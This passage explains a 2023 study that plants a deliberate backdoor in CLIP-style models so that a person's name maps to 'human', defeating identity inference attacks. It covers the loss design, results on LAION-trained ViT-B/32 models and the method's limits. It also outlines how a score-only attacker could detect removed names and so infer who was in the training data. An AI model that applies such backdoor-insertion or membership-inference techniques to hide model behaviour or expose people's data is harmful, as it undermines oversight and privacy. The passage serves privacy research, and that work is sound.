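The most direct way to protect people is to break the link between name and face in the finished model. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2023) does this with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model respond in a fixed way to a certain trigger. Attackers normally use this technique, but here the trigger is the person's name, and the response is the embedding of a neutral word such as "human".

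To remove Marta Wolny, the developer would insert her name into ordinary captions, turning "A boat on a lake" into "A boat Marta Wolny a lake". The first term in the fine-tuning loss moves the embedding of this text towards that of "A boat human a lake". A second term keeps the embeddings of ordinary captions where they were, and a third keeps the weights close to their old values. The process takes minutes and doesn't need the original training data.

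The defense was tested on people whom the Identity Inference Attack had correctly identified as being in the training data of models trained on LAION-400M. Removing up to 64 names from a ViT-B/32 model stopped the attack from identifying any of these people. ImageNet accuracy fell by only about 0.05 percentage points with weight regularization, and by 0.68 without it.

Faces were harder to remove than names. Hintersdorf and colleagues used about 30 photographs per person to train the image encoder to give each person the average embedding of many faces. This worked completely for one or two people, but when they removed more, the attack could still identify some of them. Removing 64 faces also lowered accuracy by 4.7 points. When they changed both encoders, the attack identified nobody, for any number of people tested.

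Removing a name protects the person only against tests that use that name. Hintersdorf and colleagues expect that "Terminator" could still identify Arnold Schwarzenegger if a developer changed only the text encoder. They also argue that the method stops membership attacks on single image-text pairs, but they did not test this. Changing only the text encoder should have almost no effect on such an attack against a family photo captioned "Grandma's 80th", because the caption doesn't contain the removed name.

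Removing a person's name may itself reveal that they were in the training data. After the removal, captions with the person's name had a similarity above 0.99 to the same captions with "human". A customer with score-only access could score a few dozen unrelated pictures with "a photo of Marta Wolny" and "a photo of human". If the two scores are almost always within about 0.01 of each other, someone has probably removed her name, which suggests that she was in the training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues reject a simple name filter because its list of names would leak private information, but this test would let an attacker recover much of that list. The developer could make the test less informative by also removing the names of many people who were never in the data.
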